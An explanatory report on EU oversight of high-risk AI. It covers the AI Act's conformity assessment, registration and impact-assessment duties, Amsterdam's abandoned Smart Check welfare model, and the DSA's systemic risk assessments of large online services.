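Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into something an engineer can check. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write them, assesses the result and publishes a reference in the EU's *Official Journal*. Providers who follow the standard are then presumed to comply. Providers may choose not to follow a standard, but they must then describe in detail how they met the requirements another way.

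Only one standard had been published by October 2026, and it is on quality management. On the Act's wording, it does not help the maker of the stadium system avoid a notified body. This is because the presumption of conformity in Article 40 covers the requirements for the system in Articles 8 to 15, and quality management comes under Article 17.

The European Union cited the slowness of member states as a reason for postponing the rules. That slowness also delays notified bodies, because a national authority must designate a body before it can carry out these assessments. Jacobs and colleagues report that neither the EU nor any member state had set the accreditation standard for assessors under Annex VII, although the association of European accreditation bodies had recommended one designed for organisations that certify products.

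The two delays make each other worse. Every maker of a biometric system needs a notified body until standards exist, but there will be few notified bodies until national authorities are working. If neither problem is solved by December 2027, these makers could be unable to sell new systems lawfully. The Act lets authorities temporarily admit a system before its assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, and only if they conclude that the system meets the requirements. The stadium operator would probably not qualify for this exception.

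### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Apart from moving the dates, the July 2026 amendment made its largest changes to the rules for AI in physical products. Under the original Act, a notified body could sometimes examine the AI system without examining the company's quality management. Jacobs and colleagues welcomed the Commission's proposal to close this gap but warned that its draft would let some products pass based on quality management alone. The final text requires the assessor to examine both the system and the quality management.

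Notified bodies that already assess products under the product laws may also assess the AI in those products if their competence has been verified. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the requirements for AI in products take effect.

The amendment removes machinery from the Act's conformity assessment system. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also clarifies that AI used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The Commission must identify by August 2027 where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that manufacturers do not have to meet both sets of rules.

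Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. Small and medium-sized companies that are not linked to other businesses may also simplify parts of their quality management system.

The amendment also gives the Commission a role before sale by making its AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of the high-risk systems that the office supervises. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of a very large service. An example would be software that detects emotions in people's voices, built by the company that developed the underlying model.

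In practice, the Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider pays this body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task if the body does it badly. This arrangement does not extend outside checks to any new kind of system. If a large AI company built a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the tool after sale, but the company would still assess it alone beforehand.

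### Should makers assess themselves?

Self-assessment is weak because the company deciding whether the hiring tool passes also profits from selling it. The company can reach a convenient answer without lying. IBM, for instance, counted only its software's most confident answers in its own version of the Gender Shades test and reported a far lower error rate than the outside auditors did.

One argument for self-assessment is that the developer knows its tool best, while notified bodies have more experience with lifts and medical devices than with fairness in hiring. Self-assessment also avoids the cost and delay of an outside assessment. And if the developer's assessment is wrong, the authorities can still demand its files and take the tool off the market.

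It is reasonable for now to argue that notified bodies lack expertise, but they can hire specialists and learn. The Act lets the Commission extend the notified body procedure to other Annex III uses after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Internal control produces no outside report, so the Commission's evidence on how well it works will depend largely on what national authorities find. Cost is harder to weigh because no provider has yet had to complete either procedure under the Act.

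Enforcement after sale works best when failures are visible. Annex III also covers AI that controls the water supply, and people notice if that fails. But when a hiring tool ranks applicants too low, each one sees only their own rejection, so the authorities may receive no complaint that points to a pattern. The objection to self-assessment is therefore strongest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where the harm consists of many separate decisions that nobody compares.

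Notified bodies would not remove the problem entirely. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the use of private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess. Such assessors may not be independent. An outside assessor could still have caught IBM's choice of measure by rerunning the test.

Another objection is that standards could in effect leave questions about equal treatment to a technical committee of a private organisation, where large companies can afford to send more experts than charities or trade unions can. If a standard defined how large a gap between men and women is acceptable in hiring software, for example, most developers would follow it, because they would then be presumed to comply.

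The Act contains some protection against this. The Commission can decline to publish a standard's reference or publish it with restrictions. It can also write its own specifications if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time and one of several grounds applies, such as that the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Discrimination law still applies whatever a standard contains.

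These powers help only if the Commission uses them, and by July 2026 its own specifications were late as well. But if the standard left out the number, the developer would choose the acceptable gap, as in the invented example, rather than elected lawmakers, and the developer has a more direct interest in the answer than a committee does. A standard that only specified how to measure and report the gap would at least let authorities compare hiring tools.

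Other critics, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argue that the Act overregulates and makes excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo adds that the Digital Omnibus bought time but brought changes "more cosmetic than real". According to the amendment's recitals, compliance has indeed been a heavier burden than expected, but the causes are late standards and slow authorities. If that is right, part of the burden will disappear once developers know what they have to do.

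Raposo's description fits the hiring tool fairly well. The amendment did not change the requirements on risk management, logs, instructions, human oversight and accuracy, and a large developer still has to produce the same documents, with a deadline sixteen months later. The description fits machinery less well, since manufacturers will now deal with one law instead of two. Small developers also get simpler forms. Whether the remaining requirements are excessive depends partly on the use. Writing procedures on thirteen subjects is a lot of work for a start-up with five employees, but a tool that ranks applicants for hundreds of employers can repeat a mistake far more often than a single recruiter could.

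## Who gets to see the results under the AI Act?

Most of the documents from the hiring tool's assessment stay with its developer. The bank receives the instructions for use, and the public will be able to read an entry in an EU database. National authorities can demand nearly everything else, but they must keep most of it confidential.

### The mark and the declaration

The CE mark is the easiest result to see and the least informative. Because software has no casing to print it on, Article 48 provides for an easily accessible digital mark, for example in the system's interface (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act). The bank's recruiters could find it there, but applicants would not see it because they never open the hiring tool. The mark will not carry a notified body's number because the developer assessed the tool without involving one.

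Under Annex V, the declaration of conformity names the system and its provider and lists any harmonised standards or Commission specifications the provider relied on, so a reader can tell whether the provider followed a standard or used its own methods. The declaration does not have to include test results. A reader learns that the system passed, but not, for example, whether the provider chose to accept a gap of five or ten percentage points between men and women.

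### What the database contains

The Commission must maintain a public database that is easy to navigate and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71* page. According to its *Article 49* page, providers of most Annex III systems must register before sale, and public bodies must register each such high-risk system they use. Private deployers, such as the bank, do not have to register.

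The table shows the main fields of a provider's entry, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists every field. The last column covers systems that fall within an Annex III area but that their providers consider not to be high-risk.

| Information | High-risk system | High-risk system for policing, migration or border control | System its provider considers not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
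| Who can read the entry | Everyone | The Commission and certain national authorities | Everyone, with the same exception for policing, migration and border control |
| Provider's name and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data the system uses and its basic logic | Yes | No | No |
| Whether it is on the market, discontinued or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
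| EU countries where it is available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notified body's certificate | If there is one | No | No |
| Declaration of conformity | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Condition that makes it not high-risk | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes |

Most of these fields need only a sentence or two. The provider has to give only a "basic and concise description" of the data and logic. The instructions for use reveal the most, because they must include the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm.

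A public body's entry contains its contact details, a link to the provider's entry and summaries of its impact assessments. Someone applying for a job at a ministry could therefore find out that the ministry uses the tool. Public bodies also have a reason to check the database, because they may not use a high-risk system that its provider has not registered.

Some high-risk systems will not appear in the EU database at all. AI that helps run road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity goes into national registers, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, and Article 49 does not specify whether those registers must be public. AI in medical devices and other Annex I products needs no entry unless it also has an Annex III use. Older systems can also stay out while they remain exempt from the high-risk rules.

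### Policing, migration and border control

Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems, usually data protection authorities, can open the closed section, and it contains little information. A police force that uses a high-risk system enters its contact details and a link to the provider's entry, but no summary of its impact assessments. If a provider has decided that a police tool is not high-risk, the entry does not state which condition the provider relied on. The authorities have to ask for that information separately.

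The stadium's face-recognition system would have a public entry. If its maker sold a version to the police, that entry would be closed.

Secrecy makes sense where a description of the system would help a suspect avoid detection. But the closed section also covers software that helps officials examine asylum and visa applications. Applicants might tailor their answers if they knew exactly how the software worked, but knowing only its name and which office uses it would hardly help them do so. The Act could have kept the technical details secret and still let the public see which authorities use AI, and for what.

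### When the provider decides that its system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm and meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews the result.
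- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. The hiring tool does not, because it profiles people.

A provider that uses this exemption avoids the conformity assessment and all the requirements it checks, so it has a strong incentive to interpret the exemption's conditions broadly. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system and show it to the authorities if they ask. The original Act also required the provider to register the system.

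In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this registration duty. In its published answers about the proposal, it said the change would reduce the burden for systems that perform tasks "not considered high-risk", and it expected the whole package to lower companies' costs. Industry largely welcomed the idea, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could create an enforcement loophole.

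The Commission's concern about harmless software was reasonable. The company that converts CVs gains nothing from an entry in a database of high-risk systems, and customers may wrongly take the entry as a warning. But an authority can ask for a provider's reasoning only if it knows the system exists. Without registration, a company that wrongly exempted its hiring tool might never be noticed. The cost argument is weak, since the company must write down its reasoning anyway and could copy a few sentences from it for the entry.

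Parliament and the member states kept the duty to register, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported after the two sides reached a deal in May 2026. The recitals of the final text call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The final text nevertheless removes two fields from the entry: a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and the member states where it is available. Both are in the copy of the original list that the civil liberties group Statewatch published as *Annex II*. Article 49 still refers to the second field, apparently by oversight.

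The loss of the summary matters more. The hiring tool's developer might wrongly claim that the tool only does preparatory work. If the developer gives the purpose as "scores candidates on their work history", a reader can see that this is profiling, but if it writes "helps recruiters organise applications", the claim looks plausible. The summary would have made the developer explain its claim in public, or at least put a misleading explanation on record. Without the list of countries, a national authority also can't search the database for exempted systems on its own market.

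The information that remains in the database is still useful because Article 80 lets authorities use it to choose which exempted systems to check. If they find that a system is high-risk, they can make the provider comply, and the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

### What the bank receives

The instructions for use must state the tool's accuracy and known risks and explain how the bank should interpret the rankings, how recruiters should oversee the tool and how to collect its logs. The developer has to report how the tool performs for particular groups only "when appropriate", so it could decide to leave out a lower accuracy for older applicants, although an authority might disagree. The Act gives the bank no general right to the technical documentation or the training data, so a cautious bank would ask for the bias tests before signing the contract.

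If the bank adapts the tool to choose which employees to dismiss, it becomes a provider and is entitled to more from the original developer. Since the July 2026 amendment, the Act has specified what the developer must provide where the new assessment requires it, including sufficient technical documentation, the tool's known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The developer of a system that is not high-risk can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn it into a high-risk system.

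### What authorities can demand

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data sets used to develop it, but only as far as their tasks require. The provider may have to set up remote access to the data. For the hiring tool, an authority could read the developer's bias tests, check whether the applicants in the test data resemble real ones, and rerun the tests with a different measure.

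The authority can get the source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons for its request and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can base on the documents and data, or found them insufficient. This restriction probably hinders the authority less than it seems to, because the code reveals little about what a trained model has learned. It could matter if the developer had added a fixed rule, such as one that rejects applicants with an employment gap of more than a year before the model ranks the rest. Repeated tests might expose that rule, but the code would show it directly.

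The AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises, such as those that are part of a very large service. The July 2026 amendment allows it to order a company to give access to a system and explain it, to enter and seal offices, and to appoint independent auditors. If a company refuses, the Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Office must also publish its decisions on whether a company has complied, including the company's name and the main content of the decision. As worded, the amendment applies this duty even to decisions that close a case without finding a breach.

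Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating whether a hiring tool discriminates, have their own right of access to documents under Article 77. The original Act let them request documents directly from the company. Since the amendment, they must request them from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary and pass them on without undue delay. This could help a small equality body that does not know who made the tool, but it also makes that body dependent on one of the authorities that member states have been slow to set up. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. If the documents do not settle whether the tool discriminates, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

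### Trade secrets

A company can't refuse an authority's request merely because the documents contain trade secrets. But Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it.

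EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The developer's method of selecting training data could easily qualify. Error rates for men and women are a harder case, because a competitor could not use them to copy the tool, but the developer might still argue that they are confidential business information. An official who is unsure has an incentive to withhold them, since publishing carries the greater risk for the official.

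Article 78 makes an exception for cases that the EU's trade secrets directive exempts, such as exposing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The exception may protect an employee who leaks evidence of discrimination, but it does not give a journalist a right to see the file. A rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, though the Act does not entitle her to read the authority's findings.

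The rules are stricter for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities develop themselves. The technical documentation stays on their premises, and only officials with the right security clearance may examine it.

### What an applicant or a journalist could learn

The rejected applicant would first have to identify the tool. The bank must tell her that it used a high-risk system, but the Act does not expressly require it to name the product, and she can't look up the bank in the database. If she does learn the name, she can see from the entry roughly what data the tool uses. If the entry lists dates of employment, she could suspect that her career break counted against her, and she might read in the instructions that the tool is less reliable for people with irregular careers. She would still need an explanation from the bank to learn the reasons for her own ranking.

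A journalist could do more, because a machine-readable database allows comparisons across all entries. They could count the hiring tools on the market, list the public bodies that use them, find recalled systems and see which companies most often claim that their systems are not high-risk. They could also compare the accuracy figures in the instructions, but only with care, since each provider chooses its own measure and may be the only one to have checked the result.

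The database entries will not show which private companies use a system, how many people it has ranked or how many have complained. They also leave out the technical documentation and reports of serious incidents. The database would be more useful for finding systems to investigate than for showing how they behave. A journalist could pick a hiring tool from it and test the tool with matched applications, if an employer or the developer allowed access.

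### A database that has not opened

As of December 2026, nobody can do any of this. The Commission has postponed the database's launch to the second half of 2027, according to Henning's Euractiv article *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026). *The View from Brussels # 27-2026* (2026), a newsletter from the German internet industry association eco, gives the third quarter. The Commission's website for the database is labelled "POC", presumably for proof of concept. In August 2026 its home page, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, described the register but showed no entries or entry count.

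It is less clear whether companies must already register. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems but not Article 49, and Henning pointed out that this could mean the duty to register began on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* also records the duty as formally applicable from that date. In practice there is nothing to register until the classification rules take effect on 2 December 2027. If the database opens in the third quarter of that year, providers will have two to five months to enter their systems before the rules take effect.

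## What do impact assessments ask, and what do they disclose?

The developer of the hiring tool assesses it once for all its customers. It cannot know who applies for jobs at a particular bank or whether the recruiters there ever look past the first ten names, but the bank can find out. EU law can require organisations to write down how a planned use could affect people, through the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and, from December 2027, the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

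### The data protection impact assessment

A DPIA is due when a planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people, and Article 35 of the GDPR names three kinds of use that always need one:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale use of especially sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions
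- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public

National data protection authorities publish lists of further cases that require a DPIA. The bank would need a DPIA for the hiring tool because the tool profiles applicants and its rankings influence who gets a job.

A DPIA has four compulsory parts. The bank has to describe what it will do with applicants' data and why. It has to assess whether this is necessary and proportionate, for instance whether its recruiters could manage with less data or without the tool. It also has to assess the risks to applicants and set out its measures against them. Necessity is probably the hardest part to assess honestly, because the bank may find that it does not need the tool.

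The law leaves the length and method open. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines both assessments, runs to 64 pages. Its data protection part covers the legal basis for using the data, children's data, the use of data to train AI and the views of the people concerned. The GDPR requires an organisation to seek these views only "where appropriate". The organisation must also ask its data protection officer, if it has one, for advice and review the assessment when the risk changes.

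If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts. If the authority thinks the plan would break the GDPR, it must give written advice within eight weeks, a deadline it can extend by six weeks, and it may prohibit the use. But the organisation itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough, so a bank that rates the remaining risk as moderate can start without showing the DPIA to anyone, although the authority may ask for it later.

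The GDPR does not require organisations to publish their DPIAs, but Europe's data protection authorities recommended in 2017 that they consider publishing at least a summary of each one.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not include a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), the European Parliament added it to what is mainly a product safety law. The FRIA builds on the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and on the human rights impact assessment, which companies have used to study, for example, how a mine affects people nearby.

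Article 27, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, requires four groups of deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services such as education or health care, must carry one out for any Annex III system except those in critical infrastructure. Deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance, must carry one out for those uses.

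A private bank therefore needs a FRIA for software that scores loan applicants but not for a hiring tool. A ministry that bought the same hiring tool would need one, though a wrongly rejected job applicant suffers the same harm in either case.

For its loan-scoring software, the bank would have to describe the following. The examples are invented.

- (a) The process in which it will use the system: the software scores online applications, and a loan officer looks at those with low scores.
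- (b) The period and frequency of use: every application for the next three years.
- (c) The people and groups likely to be affected: all applicants, and especially young people and recent migrants, who have short credit histories.
- (d) The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's instructions for use: the software may refuse reliable borrowers because they have no local credit record.
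- (e) How it will carry out human oversight: which loan officers can overrule a score, and when.
- (f) What it will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how customers can complain.

The list has no equivalent of the DPIA's necessity assessment, so a deployer can complete every element without considering whether it should use the system at all. Element (f) covers what happens after something goes wrong, while designing the risk out of the system is mainly the provider's responsibility.

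The duty applies to the first use, and the deployer must update the information when it finds that something has changed. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This saves small towns a lot of work, but a provider could also supply the same text to many towns without any of them considering their own residents.

The deployer must send the results of the FRIA to the market surveillance authority, along with a completed template. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or reply. Article 27 originally required the FRIA to "complement" the DPIA. Since July 2026, the deployer may refer to its DPIA or copy parts of it where the two overlap.

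The final template is late. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office published a draft on 16 November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027. It also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. The draft's questions follow elements (a) to (f). The final version will be compulsory and available as an online form.

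The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked for a public consultation and for guidance on which private companies the duty covers. The Commission has since opened the consultation, and a draft notice accompanying the template addresses which companies are covered.

### What leaves the organisation

The EU database will publish summaries of fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) and data protection impact assessments only from public authorities and those acting for them. It will not publish summaries from police, migration, asylum or border authorities. A bank will send its FRIA on loan scoring only to the market surveillance authority, so the public will not see a summary. The same is true of an insurer's FRIA on life and health insurance pricing, the other private use that the Act singles out.

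| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |
| Who owes it | Any organisation whose planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance |
| Is the use necessary? | Compulsory question | Not among the listed elements |
| Views of affected people | Sought "where appropriate" | The recitals suggest it for some cases |
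| Role of the regulator | Consulted if a high risk remains | Notified of the results, with narrow exceptions |
| What the public sees | Nothing compulsory, except a summary for most public authorities that use high-risk AI | A summary for most public authorities |

### Rating a risk to someone's rights

Both assessments use terms from risk management, in which a company multiplies the likelihood of a loss by its size. A 1% chance of losing €1 million costs €10,000 on average, the same as a 10% chance of losing €100,000. The company can add up these expected losses, insure against them, and accept them if it expects to earn more.

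This arithmetic works because the same company bears the losses and receives the profits. If the bank refuses an applicant because of her ethnic origin, she gets no share of what it earns on other loans. Losses in euros can also offset each other, but protecting her privacy better does not make up for discriminating against her.

Mantelero argues that an assessment should rate the risk to each right separately, in words instead of numbers, and never combine the ratings into an overall score. An average can hide a serious risk. If a welfare system is rated from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest risk, and gets 1 for privacy, 1 for access to a court and 4 for discrimination, its average is 2, which looks acceptable. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many of the people concerned are exposed to it. Severity depends on how grave the harm is and how hard it is to undo. A family that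 loses its home after months without benefits suffers more severe harm than one whose payment is delayed, even if the same error caused both.

The Commission has offered EU-funded researchers a method of this kind. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method has four levels for likelihood and four for severity, and does not average them across rights.

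Most rights can still be weighed against other interests. For instance, EU law permits an authority to interfere with privacy when doing so is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, so the assessor has to consider what the system is for. Mantelero also points out that the AI Act accepts some risk to people in return for innovation. Separate ratings in words keep a serious problem from being hidden by an average, but they still leave the assessor discretion, since one official's "medium" may be another's "high".

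### What researchers expect assessments to achieve

Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, treat the DPIA as a source of explanations. An organisation that has examined a system properly can explain how it works overall, how it treats particular groups and why it reached a particular decision. The rejected applicant at the bank could then learn that the tool generally ranks people with career breaks lower, which she could not work out from her own result. Kaminski and Malgieri therefore regard the lack of a duty to publish the DPIA as a weakness.

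*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) distinguishes two aims of impact assessments. The first is to make a company think about harm while it can still change the design. The second is to leave a record from which lawmakers can learn what companies know and do. Selbst expects companies to fall short of the first aim because they want to avoid liability and release products quickly. A bank that writes "this tool may disadvantage women" has created evidence for a future lawsuit, so its lawyers will prefer vaguer wording, and the assessment can become mere paperwork. The second aim is more robust, because regulators can learn how an industry works even from imperfect records.

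Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) raise a different problem in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, which is that assessments measure "impacts" in place of harms. An assessor chooses which impacts to measure, and the choice depends on who takes part. If a welfare office measures only differences in error rates between groups, its assessment will record nothing about what an unannounced home visit is like for someone who has done nothing wrong. The office could score well on every impact it measures while the people it investigates remain worse off.

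### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced this disagreement when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by reporters from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, reconstructs how the city designed and tested the model.

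Caseworkers decided which applications to send to investigators, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and find more of the real errors. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and had it score applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to the 15 characteristics.

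The city prepared thoroughly. Its *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch national Algorithm Register lists a DPIA, a human rights and algorithms impact assessment and an AI impact assessment, among others. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates, raised objections that led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, writing that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city argued in the register that better selection would make the checks more proportionate by sparing people unnecessary investigations. The council was questioning whether the city should screen every applicant this way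 at all, while the city was comparing the model with caseworkers.

The city had defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigations across groups. In May 2022 its analysts found that the model did not meet this definition. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. Leaving nationality and gender out of the data had not prevented the bias.

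The analysts also tested the caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. Caseworkers more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women. This comparison can help show whether a biased model is still an improvement on the people it replaces or only wrongly flags a different group.

To correct the model, the analysts reweighted the past cases used in training so that errors by applicants with a non-Western nationality counted for less and errors by those with a Western nationality counted for more. In tests after this change, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

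From April to July 2023, the city tried the model on live applications, with an employee checking each recommendation, and the bias returned. According to a summary of the investigation by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, it now included bias against women, although the first version had been harder on men. The city concluded that the model was neither fair nor effective enough and abandoned it.

Amsterdam disclosed far more than the law required. It published the DPIA, and after a public records request it gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants. The reporters could then confirm the bias independently and test how the model would treat an invented applicant.

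The register discloses much less. Its entry for Smart Check, in a version dated September 2025, two years after the project ended, lists the system as out of use without giving a reason. The entry still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it contains no results from the pilot. A resident who relied on the register would think that the city had given up a successful system.

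A FRIA summary might have the same defect, because elements (a) to (f) cover a planned use and its expected risks but do not require trial results.

### How organisations assess AI in practice

Amsterdam was unusual. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about systems in use or under development in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The systems dealt with asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance and business risks, and some also tested for bias.

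Their awareness of other rights was limited. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in policing mentioned the presumption of innocence. One organisation using an asylum tool treated the protection of applicants' rights as one of its "unspoken premises". An employer had measured its system's bias by gender and age, but the result led to no new measures. One provider had not written internal guidelines because too few customers asked about fundamental rights.

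Organisations relied heavily on human oversight to reduce the risks they did identify. This safeguard is weak if the person overseeing the system tends to trust it or shares its biases. The FRIA requires deployers to describe their oversight, but the description doesn't show whether officials ever overrule a score.

A few dozen interviews cannot show how common these habits are across Europe. FRA held them between summer 2024 and early 2025, before any organisation had to carry out a FRIA or had a template for one, so practice may improve. But the DPIA was already compulsory, and the GDPR covers risks to all rights and freedoms, not only privacy. Most interviewees had apparently read it more narrowly. FRA has recommended a FRIA template that names the rights at stake in each area, which would help. Guidance from civil society is also available, such as ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights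 Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which takes public authorities through five phases.

### Are self-written assessments worth having?

Critics object that the organisation that wants to use a system also writes the assessment, chooses which harms to consider and usually keeps the result to itself. In most cases, it has already spent money on the system before it writes the assessment. FRA concluded that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough staff and expertise. It had earlier found that some data protection authorities lacked the resources for their existing work. An authority that receives thousands of FRIAs may read very few of them.

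Amsterdam's Smart Check partly supports the usual defence of impact assessments, that they make an organisation ask questions before anyone is harmed. The city simplified its model after hearing from the Participation Council, found the first bias before the model was used on real applications, and stopped after a pilot of about three months. But it learned these things from consultation, bias tests and the pilot, none of which Article 27 requires. A city could complete the article's six elements without them and put the same model into full use.

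Publishing every FRIA would let outsiders find such omissions, but it might also encourage the vague language that Selbst expects. A bank will be more candid about its loan software in a confidential document than in one that customers' lawyers can read. The public summaries would be more useful if they had to include error rates by group, which are harder to make vague than a paragraph about risks.

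The confidential forms could have some value even if the authority does not study each one. Every deployer will answer the same questions, so an authority could compare how twenty banks describe the same loan-scoring software. If nineteen list recent migrants as a group at risk and one does not, the authority can contact that bank first.

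## How do the largest online services assess their own risks, and what has that disclosed?

Very large online services must publish the results of their yearly risk assessments, whereas a bank can keep its impact assessments private. The reports have come out in batches, in November 2024, November 2025 and late 2026, so outsiders can compare companies and years. In 2026 the Commission fined two online marketplaces whose assessments it judged inadequate, which gave the first official indication of what a good assessment has to contain.

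### What the DSA requires

Article 34 of the DSA makes each very large service look for "systemic" risks, a term that the law does not define. The service must consider both harm that already occurs and harm it can foresee, in four groups:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, hate speech and dangerous products
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child
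- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

The service also has to examine how its own systems affect these risks. Article 34 lists recommender systems and other algorithms, content moderation, the terms of use and their enforcement, the selection of advertisements, and the service's use of data. A video platform, for example, has to assess both whether people upload videos that encourage eating disorders and whether its recommender system will fill a teenager's feed with them after she watches one. The assessment must also cover deliberate misuse, such as fake accounts, and differences between countries and languages.

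A service must assess its risks at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It might change its recommender system, check users' ages or switch off autoplay for minors. It must also consider how these measures affect people's rights, because a filter that removes every post about drugs would also remove advice on how to quit them.

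The DSA does not prescribe a method for assessing risks. Its recitals ask companies to use the best available scientific evidence and to test their assumptions with the groups most affected, as the European Board for Digital Services (2026) notes in its second yearly report. The Board brings together the national regulators that enforce the DSA alongside the Commission.

Article 42 requires a service to send its report to the Commission and its national regulator once the assessment is complete, but lets it wait to publish until three months after its auditor delivers the audit report. The first services had to begin assessing their risks in late August 2023, and the public saw no results until November 2024. A service may also leave confidential or sensitive passages out of the public version.

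### Scoring a risk before and after safeguards

Social media companies usually rate each risk twice. The inherent risk is what they would expect without safeguards, and the residual risk is what remains with safeguards in place. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compares how the companies did this in the first two rounds of assessments. The table shows the tiers Meta gave to three kinds of illegal content in its 2024 reports. A higher tier means a higher risk.

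| Type of content | Facebook, inherent | Facebook, residual | Instagram, inherent | Instagram, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The difference between the two scores shows how well Meta thinks its safeguards work. Meta claims that they lower the risk from child sexual abuse material on Facebook by three tiers. To judge that claim, a reader would need evidence such as the share of this material that Meta's software misses. According to Watolla, Meta did not even give separate scores for severity and probability behind Facebook's tiers.

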